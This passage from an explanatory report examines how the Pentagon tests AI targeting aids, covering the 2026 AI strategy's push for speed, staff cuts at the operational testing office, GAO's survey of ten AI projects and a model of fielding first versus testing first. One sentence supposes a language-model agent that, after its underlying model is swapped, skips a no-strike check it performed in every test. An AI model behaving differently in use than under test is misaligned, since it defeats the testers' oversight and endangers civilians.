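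Staff at the testing office told GAO they were concerned the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests use real munitions to find out how well a weapon destroys its target or survives a hit. A service may still thoroughly test a programme that is not on the list, but the Pentagon's independent testing office does not review the plan or report on the results.

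Software can also spread before it becomes a formal programme. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, two months before the Pentagon ordered that it become a program of record. Maven may have been tested before then, but an operational test has less influence if tens of thousands of people already depend on the software.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. A separate targeting aid normally does not require those reviews.

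Updates can also put untested software into use, and this is harder to notice. If a vendor replaces the model underlying an approved language-model agent, the agent may omit the no-strike check that it performed in every test, even though its name, interface and approval are unchanged. Unless someone repeats the tests, the unit will be relying on an approval given to different software.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

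On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy, a memorandum built around the claim that "speed wins". It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. It creates a Barrier Removal Board to remove them, which meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

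The board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, so it cannot waive operational testing of major programmes, which Congress wrote into law. The independent test set, the tests of data poisoning and the monitoring plans described in the previous section come from a department manual, and the board could presumably waive those. The strategy makes no exception for targeting software, but it does not order anyone to skip a test. The board could also speed up testing by finding more computers for the testers or by getting one service to accept another's results.

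The strategy also directs the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to make the latest frontier models available to troops within 30 days of public release. It makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The stated reason is that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old" while commercial ones improve so quickly.

Thirty days is plenty for some tests, since a computer can put thousands of saved questions to a new model in a few hours. Live trials take much longer. The 500 hours of flying needed to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent in the earlier example would take 62 days at eight hours a day. A trial with ordinary analysts also requires a unit that can spare them. Testers could start sooner if vendors gave them models before release, but a 30-day target still favours automated tests over trials with people, aircraft and someone playing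 the enemy. The department's testing manual does not help much because it excludes generative AI.

The strategy's measures of success create a similar pressure. The chief digital and AI officer has to track how fast projects deploy, how long each cycle of changes takes, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Officials could count wrong nominations and missed targets as part of mission impact, but the strategy does not require them to. Usage is a poor substitute for counting these errors, since analysts may use an aid heavily because it is good or because they have no time to work without it.

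Hegseth defends these choices in the Department of War's memorandum by arguing that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. The memorandum does not define the term or estimate either risk.

### Cuts to the operational testing office

The office that might have slowed a hasty deployment had already lost most of its civilian staff. Military Times reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. His order called some of its work "redundant, nonessential", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cuts could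 speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight.

The number of positions later rose to 45. GAO's table shows where the cuts fell and where the office recovered.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
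| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, so the table probably omits positions in parts of the office that no longer exist. The reorganisation abolished two directorates, including the one for policy and emerging technologies, where one would expect to find expertise on testing AI. Cyber assessment has recovered almost all its positions, while land warfare has about a quarter of the positions it had before.

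The oversight list also shrank by 92 programmes, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Not all 92 escaped scrutiny, because some programmes had finished their tests, been cancelled or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

Each person has more to do, even though the list of programmes is shorter. The office had about two programmes for each civilian position before the cuts, nearly six when staffing was lowest and nearly four after the partial recovery. These ratios are rough because the positions include administrative staff and leave out military officers. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had been given more of them, sometimes in fields they did not know well.

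Electronic warfare was one of the gaps they named, and it matters a great deal for targeting aids. A tester who knows little about jamming might check only what happens when a feed stops, and not test for delayed data or the spoofing that jamming can make easier.

The office also no longer had civilian deputies with a rank comparable to a two-star general. These deputies had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to the audit, as quoted in the Office of Senator Warren's *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026). A tester who finds a serious fault has to persuade someone to delay a programme, which may be harder for a junior official.

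GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have found without the cuts. Such a case would be hard to identify so soon, because an undocumented fault may be discovered only after an accident. Documentation matters because a commander who knows that a targeting aid fails in smoke can send smoky scenes to an analyst.

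### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The October report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, covers AI more directly. Officials had reported 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included software that identifies targets on the battlefield, processes surveillance and supports tactical decisions, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio story on KJZZ.

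The questions concerned the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, 2021 guidelines on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The table combines the answers reported by KJZZ and in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Answer | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body | 9 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | 7 |
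| Did not know whether such monitoring would happen | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had not identified any | 4 |
| Had no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |

A hazard analysis is meant to find risks, so the six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the most worrying. The four teams that had found none may be building something harmless, or they may not have looked hard enough. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are a clearer warning, because a team that does not know whether anyone will watch its system in use probably has not decided who would notice a rise in wrong labels.

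The survey provides little information about the quality of the tests. A team can test a recogniser well without writing a requirement that matches a tenet, or meet every tenet on paper with a weak test set. Some projects were also at an early stage. GAO warned that ten cases could not show how common these answers were across the department. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent.

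The officials answered between June and August 2025, before the new strategy, so the survey cannot show what the strategy changed. GAO's summaries of the projects include information up to March 2026.

The division responsible for the guidelines, which was meant to help such teams, had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where different parts of the department could discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that gap.

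The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ, and officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The tenets are also weaker than they may sound. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. Hegseth's strategy now requires all existing AI policy guidance to agree with its directives.

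### Access to test results

In January 2022, the operational testing office began putting some findings in a restricted edition of its annual report, where the public cannot see them. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who read that a targeting aid misses half of all launchers in smoke would know to use smoke to hide its launchers. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a system passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested. The department could publish whether and when an independent office tested a system, and whether the software has changed since, without revealing the system's weaknesses.

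Congress and the testers have also had trouble getting information. Lawmakers gave the office 60 days after a 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. It had not done so by May, well after the deadline given by Military Times. The office relies on a contractor-managed data repository, and a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO. Staff also lost some of the secure office space they used for classified programmes.

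GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. These lessons could include which contract terms gave the government enough access to test a model properly.

### Rules in Britain and NATO

Allied rules emphasise assurance more than the American strategy does, but rules are weak evidence of practice. The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises work on governance, risk management, training and accountability for different uses of AI. It describes preparations and does not show that British targeting aids receive more testing than American ones.

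NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to give each AI application a well-defined use and to test its safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. In principle, this would rule out replacing a model without new tests. But NATO is also under pressure to move fast. According to its military headquarters, it bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, only six months after stating what it needed. A quick purchase does not prove that testing was poor, especially for a product already in use elsewhere, but NATO's staff still needed to test it with their own data, networks and analysts.

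### Is it safer to field first and correct later?

Hegseth summed up his case for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more purchases that go wrong to make troops less likely to fight without something they need.

The argument for fielding a targeting aid with less testing is strong in wartime. While testers examine a better aid, launchers it would have found may kill people. The existing aid gets worse as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so a model that passed every test a year ago may now be worse than a new one that has had fewer tests. Use also reveals faults that a test range does not. Ukrainian crews, for example, discovered only during real missions that their provider's limits made their satellite links fail at speed. Engineers can correct software in days, while a flaw in an aircraft's wing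 might take years to fix.

A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Let $b$ be the benefit of the aid per month and $T$ the number of months that testing takes. Let $q$ be the chance that the aid has a serious fault that the tests would find, $h$ the harm that the fault would do per month in use, and $d$ the number of months before someone notices and corrects it. Testing first is better if

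$$q\,h\,d > b\,T$$

Suppose the aid would find 10 more launchers a month and testing takes three months, so waiting means missing 30 launchers. Suppose also that the aid has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, which would do as much harm each month as missing 50 launchers. If the fault would last $d$ months, the expected harm from fielding first is $0.2 \times 50 \times d$, or $10d$ launchers. If users would notice the fault within a week, the expected harm is equivalent to missing about 2 launchers, and the army should field the aid at once. If the fault would last longer than three months, the army should test first.

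The case for speed therefore depends heavily on how soon users notice a fault. A drone falling out of the sky is an obvious failure, but users may not notice that a system has missed a launcher. If the system mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the wreckage may look similar enough to seem to confirm that it was one. In Minab, the target record remained wrong for more than six years after an analyst had noted the change. Even if engineers can write a correction in a day, they can't start until someone knows it is needed. Monitoring helps users notice faults sooner, so it is especially worrying that three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether their projects would have it.

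In the calculation, harm also builds up month by month. But a strike on a school can do irreversible harm on the first day of use, and a later update can only prevent the next strike. Hegseth's distinction between the two kinds of risk is less useful here, because if the Pentagon buys an aid with a fault that its tests would have found, the risk passes from the purchasing office to troops and civilians once a unit starts using the aid.

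The amount of testing an aid needs before use can reasonably depend on what it does. An aid that suggests where to point a camera can go to users early, because a poor suggestion usually wastes a few minutes of flying, but an aid that nominates buildings for attack needs more evidence first. An army could also run a new aid alongside the existing process for a month, withhold its nominations from commanders, and then compare them with what analysts found. Testers would see how the aid handles real smoke, delays and enemy action without risking a wrong strike based on its output. They would not learn how analysts behave when they rely on the aid, so an operator trial would still be necessary.

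Testing can also become faster. In a separate review of weapons testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme plans its purchases, testing in repeated small rounds, using digital twins (detailed software copies of a system) and getting continuing feedback from users. For example, testers who help write the contract can secure access to the model before the first delivery, which would make a 30-day schedule less restrictive. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. But repeated small rounds need testers throughout a programme, and the operational testing office has far fewer testers than before May 2025.
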